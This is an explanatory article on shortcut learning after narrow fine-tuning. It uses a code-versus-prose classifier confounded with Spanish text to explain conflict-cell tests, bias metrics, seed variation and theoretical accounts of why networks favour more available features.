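# Shortcut learning after narrow fine-tuning: how neural networks generalise to new combinations of features

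## Pretraining, narrow fine-tuning and shortcuts

Shortcut learning occurs when a trained system learns a decision rule that gives right answers on its training data and similar data, but wrong answers when conditions change. Often, a property unrelated to the task happens to accompany the right answer in the training examples, so a rule based on that property scores as well as the rule the designer intended. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe image classifiers that recognise cows well on grass but fail on a cow at the beach because they had learned to detect grass.

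The problem takes a particular form in language models because they are usually trained in two stages. A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps until the outputs agree better with the training data. In the first stage, pretraining, the network trains on a large and varied dataset that isn't tied to a single application. For a language model, this means predicting words in running text such as encyclopaedia articles, novels and source code. Fine-tuning then trains the network further on a much smaller dataset for one task. For example, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, took RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on about 30 billion words, and fine-tuned it on tasks with datasets of 50,000 sentences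 each. Fine-tuning is narrow when its dataset covers only a small part of the range of the pretraining data. Such a dataset can easily contain regularities that don't hold elsewhere.

### Code and prose, Spanish and English

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a pretrained language model to sort passages into code and prose. The code examples come from the archive of a Spanish-speaking team, so their comments, error messages and variable names are all in Spanish. The prose examples come from English web pages, and nobody intended or notices the difference in language.

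A feature is a property of the input that can vary from one input to the next. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, define it as a function that takes a sentence and returns 1 if the property holds and 0 if it does not. The company's passages have two features of interest. Write c(x) = 1 when passage x is code and c(x) = 0 when it is prose; write s(x) = 1 when the text in it is Spanish and s(x) = 0 when it is English. Two features with two values each make four combinations:

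| | Spanish text | English text |
|---|---|---|
| Code | matched cell: in training, label "code" | conflict cell: absent from training |
| Prose | conflict cell: absent from training | matched cell: in training, label "prose" |

All the training passages are in the matched cells, Spanish code and English prose, where c(x) and s(x) have the same value. In the conflict cells, English code and Spanish prose, the two features correspond to different labels. A classifier that goes by the kind of text should label English code "code" and Spanish prose "prose", and one that goes by language should give the opposite labels.

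The intended concept is the feature or rule that the designer wants the label to depend on, in this case whether the passage is code. A shortcut is another rule that fits the training data but gives wrong answers where it and the intended concept disagree, in this case labelling everything Spanish as "code". Which rule counts as intended depends on what the designer wants, not on the passages themselves, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that this is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". If the company had wanted to detect Spanish, it could have used the same passages with the two labels renamed, and then language would have been the intended concept and code the shortcut.

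A training set is confounded when two features always, or nearly always, occur together in it. The word comes from statistics, where a confounder is a common cause that makes two things vary together although neither causes the other. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, treat data curation as the common cause. This fits the example well, because the decision to take code from one archive and prose from another determined both the kind of text and its language.

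Other papers use different terms for these features. Lovering and colleagues call them target and spurious features. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call them core and shortcut features in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They remark that "spurious" and "shortcut" are largely synonyms, although authors tend to use "spurious" for accidents of a badly built dataset and "shortcut" for features that a model picks up easily. Language in the code example may well be both an accident of the dataset and a feature that the model picks up easily.

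### Why high accuracy leaves the question open

Suppose the fine-tuned classifier labels every training passage correctly. Since c(x) = s(x) throughout the training set, a classifier that relies on whether a passage is code and one that relies on its language give every training passage the same label. They therefore have the same training accuracy and the same training loss, the measure of error that fine-tuning reduces. Two other rules fit the training set equally well. One labels a passage "code" only if it is both code and Spanish, and the other does so if it is either. The matched cells fix two entries of the grid and leave two open, so there are four ways to complete it, even with only two features. Warstadt and colleagues point out that any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many decision functions.

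A network can score well on its training examples by memorising them, so engineers normally set aside a random part of the data before training and test on that. Such a test set is called i.i.d., "independent and identically distributed", meaning that its examples are sampled in the same way from the same source as the training examples. The test catches memorisation, since memorised answers don't help on new passages, but a network that uses the language rule will still pass. The new passages come from the same Spanish archive and the same English web pages, so language still predicts the label perfectly. *BEE Aware of Spuriousness*, a post on a tool for diagnosing fine-tuned models, warns that metrics can look excellent until deployment if the shortcut is present in both the training and the validation data.

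A bigger test set from the same source does not help either. Let ε be the share of passages in the source that fall in the conflict cells. The language rule is wrong on exactly those passages, so its expected accuracy is 1 − ε, compared with 1 for the intended concept. If ε is zero, no number of new passages will distinguish the two rules. If one passage in a thousand is English code or Spanish prose, the language rule's expected accuracy is 99.9%, and few teams would investigate an error rate of 0.1%.

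Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with a toy dataset of stars and moons, in which each shape appears only in certain corners of the image. A classifier can solve it by shape, by counting white pixels (moons are smaller than stars) or by position, and i.i.d. testing cannot distinguish the three. Telling them apart requires a test on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way. For the code classifier, those data are passages from the conflict cells, which researchers use to measure which feature a network follows. In a real case of this example, a small language model fine-tuned on Spanish code and English prose sorted passages from the conflict cells by language.

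In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this general situation underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally strong performance on held-out data from the training source. They distinguish this from cases in which using the shortcut improves accuracy on the training source. One of their examples is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious ones. The marks may have carried information that was not visible in the skin, in which case the most accurate predictor on that source would have had to use them. The code example has no such trade-off, because fine-tuning could have produced a classifier that went by code alone and had perfect accuracy on the company's data.

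D'Amour and colleagues showed that underspecification also allows training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the initial randomness, to produce predictors that use different shortcuts. Researchers therefore need repeated runs to tell whether the data and the pretrained network reliably lead to the language rule, or whether a single fine-tuned classifier happened to learn it.

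### Representing a feature, using it, and having reason to use it

A fine-tuned network that labels English code as "prose" may still be able to tell code from prose. Explaining the error requires answering three separate questions: whether the network represents the difference between code and prose, whether it uses that difference after fine-tuning, and whether the training data determined which feature it should use.

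Each layer of a network produces a set of numbers, called its activations. The network represents code if these activations differ systematically between code and prose in a way that another procedure can detect. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier trained on the activations. Warstadt and colleagues instead fine-tune the network on an unambiguous task, in which a single feature determines the label, and test whether it succeeds on new kinds of sentences. They run this control first because asking which of two features the network tends to use makes sense only if it represents both.

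The fine-tuned classifier uses the code feature if its answer depends on whether the passage is code, with the language held fixed. A successful probe does not establish this. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) argues that high probe accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network's later layers may ignore it. The paper adds that under certain conditions a probe can beat chance even on meaningless noise. It proposes removing the information from the activations and checking whether the output changes.

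Counting the passages in each cell of the grid shows, before training starts, whether the data determines which feature to use. The company's dataset had no passages in either conflict cell, so it did not determine the feature. Adding some English code labelled "code" and some Spanish prose labelled "prose" would have ruled out the language rule, at least for a learner that took every example into account.

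Lovering and colleagues built their work around a case in which BERT, a pretrained language model, represented the better feature and had some evidence for it in its training data, but still relied on a shortcut. The task is natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. After fine-tuning, BERT tended to answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence occurred in the first, so it treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer". Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with more than 90% accuracy. The training data also contained evidence against the overlap rule, because only 90% of the examples with such an overlap were labelled "follows".

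That case is harder to explain than the code classifier's. In the code example, the training set contains no evidence against the language rule, so a network that adopts it has not missed anything in the data. As Warstadt and colleagues put it, "Neural networks are not mind readers". The failure occurs because the company's examples did not fully express what it wanted. Errors in the conflict cells therefore do not measure how well the network understands code, and a network with a perfect internal representation of code might still make them.

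When more than one rule fits the training data, the rule a network learns depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to favour some rules over others. This bias comes partly from the network's design and training procedure and, in a pretrained network, partly from pretraining. Warstadt and colleagues argue that pretraining can give a network a bias towards using certain features when it generalises, as well as the ability to extract them. Being able to extract a feature is necessary for this bias but not sufficient.

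### The term "shortcut learning", and what fine-tuning adds

The term "shortcut learning" goes back to an article by Geirhos and colleagues, who brought together failures that researchers had known for years as dataset bias, learning under covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect. The last is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. They also drew on comparative psychology, where "unintended cue learning" covers cases like the rats that appeared to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. Singh (2026) still uses their definition in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, describing shortcuts as superficial correlations that give high accuracy on familiar data and fail when the data shift.

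A network that begins with random weights, like the one in a simple experiment on stars and moons, has to form its features from the confounded data. The company's language model starts fine-tuning with features it learned in pretraining. Its pretraining data very probably included code with English comments and prose in Spanish, so it may represent language and code separately before fine-tuning begins. Fine-tuning would then largely use these existing features. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) offers some correlational evidence for this. When fine-tuned models gave wrong answers about subjects held out of training, the errors tended to agree with the predictions of a linear probe, which suggests that fine-tuning builds on the structure the probe detects.

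Pretraining does not by itself prevent shortcut learning. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (Sun and Troitskii, 2026) reports that fine-tuning pretrained, instruction-tuned models often introduces shortcuts alongside knowledge of the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute the problem to fine-tuning's weight updates, which do not separate the part of the training signal that belongs to the task from the part that merely accompanies it. A preference formed in pretraining can make a shortcut more or less likely. In the company's case, a pretrained network that favours the kind of text will become the classifier the company wanted, even though the dataset did not require it, while one that favours language will become a detector of Spanish and still get an excellent test score.

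## How held-out combinations show which rule was learned

To find out which rule a fine-tuned classifier follows, researchers leave some combinations of features out of fine-tuning and then test the classifier on them. Warstadt and colleagues built the Mixed Signals Generalization Set for this purpose, and found that only their most heavily pretrained model regularly relied on grammatical features rather than superficial ones. Their procedure needs few changes to test the company's code classifier.

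### The procedure

The researcher first chooses two features whose four combinations can all occur. Warstadt and colleagues made 20 pairs by matching each of four linguistic features, such as whether the main verb ends in "ing", with each of five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains the word "the".

The next step is to run control tasks, which test whether the network can learn each feature alone. One copy of the pretrained network learns to separate code from prose, with both languages in each class. Another learns to separate Spanish from English, with code and prose in each class. Warstadt and colleagues discarded a model's results for any pair of features if the model scored below 0.7 on either control task, where 1 is a perfect score. While designing the dataset, they also dropped some features, such as whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms, which only the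 model with the most pretraining could learn. Even when a model passes both controls, one feature may still be easier to learn than the other, and the main test partly measures that difference.

The researcher then fine-tunes a fresh copy of the pretrained network on the matched cells only, here Spanish code and English prose. If the network gives its labels as text, they should be neutral letters such as X and Y, because the word "code" would hint at the intended concept.

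Finally, the researcher stops training, gives the classifier new passages from all four cells and records its accuracy in each cell separately.

### Scores and their formulas

Suppose the company tests its classifier on 100 passages of English code and 100 of Spanish prose, with these results:

| | Labelled "code" | Labelled "prose" |
|---|---|---|
| English code | 20 | 80 |
| Spanish prose | 90 | 10 |

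The intended concept is code, so the classifier is right on 20% of the English code and 10% of the Spanish prose. Accuracy on the conflict cells is the average of the two:

A = (accuracy on English code + accuracy on Spanish prose) / 2 = (20% + 10%) / 2 = 15%

Averaging the accuracies of the cells gives each cell equal weight, even when they differ in size. With 900 passages of English code and 100 of Spanish prose, a classifier that labelled every passage "code" would be right on 90% of the pooled passages, but its average accuracy over the two cells would be 50%.

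Ordinary test accuracy would hide the classifier's 15% accuracy on mismatched cells. If matched cells make up 95% of a test set and the classifier scores 99% on them, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 15%, or about 94.8%.

Warstadt and colleagues use the Matthews correlation, which measures how closely the predicted labels agree with the correct ones on a scale from −1 to 1. Take "code" as the positive label. Then TP (true positives) counts code labelled "code", FN (false negatives) code labelled "prose", TN (true negatives) prose labelled "prose", and FP (false positives) prose labelled "code". The formula is

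MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

and for the company's classifier it gives

MCC = (20 × 10 − 90 × 80) / √(110 × 100 × 100 × 90) = −7,000 / 9,950 ≈ −0.70.

Warstadt and colleagues call this the linguistic bias score when they compute it on the conflict cells. A score of 1 means that the classifier consistently follows the linguistic feature, −1 that it consistently follows the surface feature, and 0 that it does neither. In the company's case, 1 would mean consistently following code and −1 consistently following language, so −0.70 shows a strong but imperfect reliance on language.

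With conflict cells of equal size, the Matthews correlation adds little to accuracy. A formula that Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) derive in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* reduces in this case to (2A − 1) / (2√(β(1 − β))), where A is accuracy and β is the share of passages that the classifier labels "code". Here 2A − 1 is −0.70 and β is 0.55, so the denominator is almost exactly 1 and the correlation is also about −0.70. Chicco and colleagues also warn that any single number omits information found in the full table of counts, and they advise reporting the counts so that readers can judge how reliable the score is.

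Both measures treat every error alike, however confident the classifier was. The log-odds difference takes confidence into account. For each passage, let p be the probability that the classifier gives to the label the intended concept calls for. The log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is positive when the classifier leans towards that label and negative when it leans away. The log-odds difference D is the average of the two cell means:

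D = (mean log-odds on English code + mean log-odds on Spanish prose) / 2

A positive D means that the classifier follows code on balance, and a negative D means that it follows language. A passage with p = 0.4 contributes −0.4 and one with p = 0.001 contributes −6.9, although both count equally as mistakes in the accuracy score. D is therefore useful for comparing two classifiers that both score 0%, and researchers have used it to rank features by strength. A general lean towards answering "code" cancels out of D, because it raises the log-odds on English code by the same amount as it lowers them on Spanish prose. However, a few extremely confident answers can dominate the mean, so D and accuracy may give different results for which feature the classifier mostly follows.

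Worst-group accuracy is more common in work on removing shortcuts. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut feature, and report the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst:

worst-group accuracy = the minimum, over all groups g, of the accuracy on g

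With two labels, code and prose, and two languages, the groups are the four cells of the grid, and the company's classifier has a worst-group accuracy of 10%. One of Sagawa and colleagues' datasets, Waterbirds, combines photographs of birds with backgrounds of water or land, and most of the waterbirds appear on water. A standard image network fine-tuned on it reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set but 60.0% on the worst group. Recent papers still report both average and worst-group accuracy, including *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025).

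Worst-group accuracy measures how badly a classifier can fail, but it is poor evidence of which rule caused the failure. For example, it is 0% both for a classifier that relies entirely on language and for one that answers "code" to every input.

### What 0%, 50% and 100% mean

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that several simple rules would have in each cell, with code as the intended concept.

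| Rule for answering "code" | Spanish code | English prose | English code | Spanish prose | Conflict cells together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If it is code | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| If it is Spanish | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only if it is both code and Spanish | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| If it is code, Spanish or both | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Always | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
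| Never | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| By kind of text for half the passages in each cell, by language for the rest | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A score of 100% on the conflict cells means the classifier classified every passage by code, and a score of 0% means it classified every passage by language. A score of 50% fits five of these rules. Some of them use both features, some use neither, and the last is a real mixture.

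The scores for the two conflict cells distinguish the mixture from the others, because the mixture scores 50% in both cells while the others score 0% in one and 100% in the other. These scores cannot distinguish a classifier that requires both features from one that always answers "prose", because both get all the English code wrong and all the Spanish prose right. The matched cells can, because the classifier that requires both features labels Spanish code correctly, while the one that always answers "prose" gets all of it wrong. This matters in practice because fine-tuning sometimes collapses to a constant label when the two features are about equally strong.

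The Matthews correlation also fails to distinguish a classifier that gives every passage in the conflict cells the same label from one that tosses a coin. When every label is the same, one column of the count table is empty and the formula becomes 0/0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, replace the zeros with a small number, let it shrink, and obtain a limit of 0. They also expect a value of 0 from coin tossing, so readers need the cell scores to interpret a linguistic bias score of 0.

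Cell scores can identify a mixture, but they don't show which kind it is. The classifier may be unsure about each passage, with log-odds near zero, or it may be confident about every passage but rely on language in long ones and on code in short ones. The log-odds of individual passages distinguish these cases.

### When the training data favour one feature

The conflict test leaves both conflict cells out of training, so the code rule and the language rule fit the training data equally well. In a missing-cell test, the researcher adds examples from one of those cells to the training set and tests on the other. For example, the company could add Spanish prose labelled "prose" and then test the classifier on English code alone. The language rule would no longer fit the training set, because it would label the Spanish prose "code".

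Two of the four ways to complete the grid still fit the training labels. One classifies passages by the kind of text, and the other answers "code" only for passages that are both code and Spanish. The training set favours the first rule in that a single feature now explains every label, but it does not strictly exclude the second.

In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) run both tests, which they call "cue conflict" and "partial exposure", and add a baseline called "zero shot". To run this baseline, the company would fine-tune the network on Spanish code and Spanish prose, with no English, and then test it on English code. The result would show whether the network has learned to recognise code and can do so in a language that was absent from fine-tuning.

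They use the three conditions to separate two tendencies. One is a preference for a particular feature. The other concerns how many features a learner uses. A rule-based learner uses as few as the labels require, so after seeing Spanish prose labelled "prose" it would ignore language and label English code correctly. An exemplar-based learner compares a new passage with the training examples on all its features. English code resembles Spanish code in kind and English prose in language, so these two comparisons favour opposite labels. The added Spanish prose has neither feature in common with English code and does nothing to break the tie. Such a learner would remain undecided, just as in the conflict test. Dasgupta and colleagues measure the two tendencies as

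feature-level bias = accuracy in the conflict test − 0.5

exemplar bias = accuracy in the baseline − accuracy in the missing-cell test

with every accuracy taken on the same held-out cell.

In one experiment, a small recurrent network was trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The competing feature was the word "film", which occurs in about half of the reviews and equally often in both classes, so reviews could be chosen to create any pairing of word and sentiment. On the held-out combination, the network scored 19.7% in the conflict test, 84% in the baseline and 30.1% in the missing-cell test. The feature-level bias was therefore about −0.3, in favour of the word "film", and the exemplar bias was 0.54.

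The 30.1% is the more surprising of the two low scores. Reviews without "film" occurred in both classes, so the word alone could not explain the labels. But the reviews that the missing-cell test added to the baseline all contained "film" and all belonged to the same class, so the word became correlated with the label. The rule that the network had learned in the baseline could have classified these reviews without extra loss, yet adding them made the network score far lower than when no training review contained the word. The same thing happened with photographs of faces. When the task was to recognise men and the held-out cell was blond men, an image network scored about 60% after training on the other three cells and about 75% when Dasgupta and colleagues also removed blond women from training. A low score in a missing-cell test therefore need not mean that the network failed to learn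 the intended concept.

Dasgupta and colleagues argue that these effects depend on which cells contain training examples, rather than on the overall correlation between the two features. In their missing-cell test the correlation was 0.58, and other training sets with the same correlation led to much higher accuracy on the test cell. However, because the classes were balanced, a correlation of 0.58 and an empty test cell fix the proportions in all the other cells, so every other training set with that correlation had to include some examples from the test cell. The comparison is good evidence for reporting the count in each cell, but it does not separate the exemplar bias from the benefit of having seen the test combination.

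### Whether the network has made an error

One objection to the conflict test is that it seems unfair to give a network a score of 15% for adopting the language rule when that rule fits all its training data.

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) formalise this worry in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. A test is fair only if the training data are sufficient for the generalisation it demands. Otherwise, a model may fail because of a limit of the data "that no model could overcome". They break a task into small functions that each combine a few inputs, and show that a training set is fair if it presents every function with every possible combination of its inputs. For example, a network learning to evaluate logical sentences must see "if … then" with all four combinations of true and false, but it need not see every sentence that produces them. If we treat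 the company's label as one function of kind and language together, a fair training set would have to cover all four cells. Neither the conflict test nor the missing-cell test meets this standard, although the missing-cell test's data favour one answer.

One view is that the conflict test measures a preference. For Dasgupta and colleagues, the way a learner treats new cases reveals its inductive bias. People have such biases too. When they learn a new word from objects whose shape and colour always go together, they tend to apply it to other objects of the same shape. Psychologists call this a shape bias and don't treat it as a mistake.

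If the company had wanted to detect Spanish instead, the same 200 answers would give an accuracy of 85% and a Matthews correlation of +0.70, and the log-odds difference would keep its size but change its sign. The classifier would be the same, so the scores measure which feature it follows and how consistently, while the designer's intention determines only which end of the scale counts as success. The result still matters to the company because a classifier that relies more on language will mislabel its English code.

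The word "error" is more appropriate when the training data contain evidence against the shortcut. In Waterbirds, 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so a rule based only on the background does not fit the training set. The standard network correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, including waterbirds on land, but only 60.0% of new images in the worst group. It had fitted the exceptions without learning to treat similar birds the same way. Geiger and colleagues likewise found that standard networks failed to generalise as required on artificial tasks that met the researchers' standard of fairness, so a lack of data does not explain every such failure.

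### Safeguards

A conflict score is informative only if the network has to apply a feature to unfamiliar material. Classifiers trained and tested on sentences from the same templates can do well by memorising keywords or sentence patterns. Warstadt and colleagues therefore wrote separate templates for training and testing, and where a task depended on particular words, such as irregular verbs, they split those words between the two sets. For the company, this would mean testing on code from other projects and prose from other websites.

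The classifier may fail on new material for reasons unrelated to the two features. Warstadt and colleagues check for this with auxiliary data, which are sentences from the matched cells written in the new templates. Both rules give the same answers on these sentences, so low accuracy means that the network has not generalised to the new templates. Its score on the conflict cells is then only weak evidence of which rule it learned.

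The score also depends on which examples a cell contains. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of species in the smallest group of the Waterbirds dataset. The worst-group accuracy of PDE, an existing training method, fell by about 34.7%, even though the combination of bird type and background stayed the same.

Another safeguard is to repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same inference dataset. Accuracy on the standard test ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, but on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, it ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. A single run could therefore have led to very different conclusions about BERT's use of word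 order. Choosing a supposedly good seed does not solve this problem. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports large variation across five seeds on several standard language tasks, with no seed consistently better than the others, not even 42, which many practitioners believe to be lucky.

Averaging over seeds can also produce a misleading 50%. If half of the runs follow code perfectly and half follow language perfectly, the mean is 50% even though no run scores near it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) documents such a split in networks trained to add numbers, with one group of runs succeeding and the other failing. Researchers should therefore publish every run's score along with any average.

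The pretraining seed can also affect how a network generalises after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares 266 pretraining seeds at checkpoints with nearly the same pretraining loss and finds that the networks still generalised differently. The seed set the initial weights and the order of the training data, but neither predicted the result when the researchers recombined it with other seeds. Results from repeatedly fine-tuning one downloaded model therefore may not hold for models pretrained the same way with other seeds.

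The last safeguard is to reverse the pairing. The researcher fine-tunes another copy on English code and Spanish prose, then tests it on Spanish code and English prose. A network with a general preference for language will now label English passages "code" and Spanish ones "prose". If it goes by language with one pairing and by the kind of text with the other, the result depends on the particular combinations in training, and neither run alone shows that the network prefers one feature. The preferred feature usually stays the same after a reversal, but for some pairs it changes.

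## Theory: why one feature wins over another

In the company's dataset, language and kind of text predict the label equally well, so the labels alone cannot explain why a classifier would rely on one more than the other. That must depend on how the two features appear in the network's inputs and activations, and on how training adjusts the weights. Researchers have worked this out mathematically for networks much simpler than a language model.

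### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is the probability that the feature alone gives the right label. Availability covers whatever else makes a network more likely to use the feature than its predictivity would justify. Both features in the company's training set have a predictivity of 1, so on this account any preference between them comes from availability.

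Such a broad definition could become circular, since researchers might call a feature available merely because networks use it. Hermann and colleagues avoid this by generating datasets in which they set both properties in advance. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Given the label, each number follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, centred on μ when y is +1 and on −μ when y is −1. The sign of z then serves as a guess at the label, and the predictivity is

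ρ = P(sign(z) = y)

A larger μ moves the two curves apart and raises the predictivity. For ρ = 0.9, μ has to be about 1.28.

The network does not receive these numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The factor α, called amplification, determines how far the input moves when the feature changes, and it has no effect on predictivity. Language might have a high amplification in the company's passages, because signs of it appear in almost every line. Another way to change availability is nesting. Here the researchers pass a feature through random nonlinear layers, so that the network has to undo a complicated transformation to recover it.

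Some use of the shortcut can be justified, because the best possible classifier combines two features if each adds evidence about the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore compare each network with the optimal classifier for the same data, which they find with linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method. They test both on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. If ŷ is the predicted label, coded as +1 or −1, the two measures are

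reliance = |average of ŷ × sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ × sign(z_c)|

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

Reliance is 1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. If a classifier is right wherever the two features agree, its reliance is 1 − 2A, where A is its accuracy on the conflict cells. For example, an accuracy of 15% on those cells would give a reliance of 0.70.

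When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, an eight-layer network favoured the more available one. It also favoured a shortcut that was less predictive than the core feature if the shortcut was amplified enough, for example with a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplification. The bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in nonlinear networks than in linear ones.

The same happened with images of a coloured circle and a coloured square. ResNet-18, an image network, favoured the shape that covered four times as many pixels, even when the other shape's colour predicted the label better. This may help explain why classifiers often rely on the background, which tends to fill more of an animal photograph than the animal does. On the Waterbirds dataset, enlarging the bird or removing parts of the background made networks rely more on the bird, even though the background predicted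 the label just as well as before.

### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose a training step adjusts the weights slightly to improve the answer on one passage, x′. The network uses the same weights for every passage, so its output on another passage, x, changes too. The neural tangent kernel, k(x, x′), measures how strongly a step on x′ affects the output on x. It is the dot product of two gradients,

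k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where f is the network's output and each gradient lists how much that output would change if each weight changed slightly.

For a linear classifier, the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs, so a training step on a Spanish passage most affects passages whose inputs point in a similar direction. If inputs differ more by language than by kind of text, those will mostly be other Spanish passages.

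In an extremely wide network the kernel barely changes during training, so researchers can calculate the whole course of training by splitting the network's output into eigenfunctions of the kernel. An eigenfunction is a pattern of outputs across the data that training strengthens or weakens as a unit, and its eigenvalue λ sets the speed. With a squared-error loss and a learning rate η, the fraction of a pattern's initial error that remains after time t is e^(−ηλt), so doubling the eigenvalue halves the time needed to learn the pattern.

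Hermann and colleagues apply this method to a very wide two-layer network. To make the calculation possible, they assume that the examples of each class lie close to their mean. For networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, they also approximate the kernel with a quadratic formula. They then rescale one feature at a time and calculate how much this changes the pattern of the network's predictions.

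The linear network's kernel has only one eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue. Rescaling either feature changes the size of the outputs but not their pattern, so the network is equally sensitive to both features, however available each is. The ReLU kernel has two such eigenfunctions, and rescaling a feature changes the balance between them. The ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of α and μ.

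If the two features are equally predictive, the more available one always has the larger product of μ and amplification. A less predictive feature can also have the larger product if it is amplified enough. For example, predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 give μ values of about 1.28 and 1.04, so the less predictive feature needs only about 1.24 times the other's amplification.

The theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. It measures sensitivity with derivatives, and the two features first differ in the ninth derivative, so the difference is tiny for small rescalings. The conclusion that shortcut bias is inevitable in nonlinear networks depends on the tight clusters and the approximate kernel.

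### A linear classifier on the conflict cells

The theorem on linear networks concerns the effect of rescaling a feature. A short calculation shows that a linear classifier can still label the conflict cells according to the more available feature, so the theorem does not imply that both features have equal influence there.

Suppose that each feature shifts a pretrained network's average activations by a fixed amount, measured from the average of the four cells. Spanish text shifts them by u and English text by −u, while code shifts them by v and prose by −v. The two classes in the company's training set, Spanish code and English prose, then have mean activations u + v and −u − v. A simple linear classifier points from one class mean to the other:

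w = (u + v) − (−u − v) = 2(u + v)

It takes the dot product of w with a passage's activations and answers "code" if the result is positive. Spanish prose has the mean u − v, and its score is

w · (u − v) = 2(u + v) · (u − v) = 2(u·u − u·v + v·u − v·v) = 2(|u|² − |v|²)

The middle terms cancel even if u and v are not perpendicular. English code has the mean −u + v and gets the opposite score. The classifier therefore sorts both conflict cells by language if u is longer than v, and by the kind of text if v is longer.

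If u has length 3 and v has length 2, Spanish prose scores 2 × (9 − 4) = 10. With perpendicular vectors, the scores in the four cells are:

| Cell | Mean activation | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | u + v | 26 | "code" |
| English prose | −u − v | −26 | "prose" |
| Spanish prose | u − v | 10 | "code" |
| English code | −u + v | −10 | "prose" |

The classifier gets both matched cells right and both conflict cells wrong. Its score on the conflict cells is a difference between |u|² and |v|², one number for each feature. Researchers have measured feature strengths of the same form in trained classifiers.

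This calculation assumes that the shifts add up, so code changes the activations in the same way in Spanish as in English. Suppose instead that the combination also matters, adding a vector t to the matched cells and subtracting it from the conflict cells. If the classifier puts its boundary halfway between the two class means, both conflict scores fall by 4(u + v) · t. With the lengths above and (u + v) · t = 3, Spanish prose scores −2 and English code −22. The classifier now labels both cells "prose", so Spanish code is the only cell it labels "code".

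Another assumption is that training finds the direction between the class means. The first step of gradient descent from zero weights points that way if the classes are balanced, and the weights stay close to that direction if training strongly penalises large weights.

However, a classifier that accounts for variation around the means may rely on the other feature. If the variation along u is independent of the variation along v, linear discriminant analysis in effect divides each squared length by the variance in its direction. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 along u and 1 along v. The squared lengths of 9 and 4 become 1 and 4, and Spanish prose scores −6 instead of 10, so the classifier relies on the kind of text. In the artificial datasets of Hermann and colleagues, amplifying a feature also amplifies its variation, so these ratios stay the same. This probably helps explain why their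 linear networks had little shortcut bias.

The calculation also treats the activations as fixed, which suits a probe better than fine-tuning, because fine-tuning changes them. Reversing the pairing tests how much this matters. If the company trained on English code and Spanish prose instead, the class-mean classifier would on balance follow the same feature as before, because changing the sign of u does not change its length. Some fine-tuned networks do follow the other feature after a reversal, so their behaviour must depend on something the calculation omits.

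### Shortcut features as top eigenfunctions

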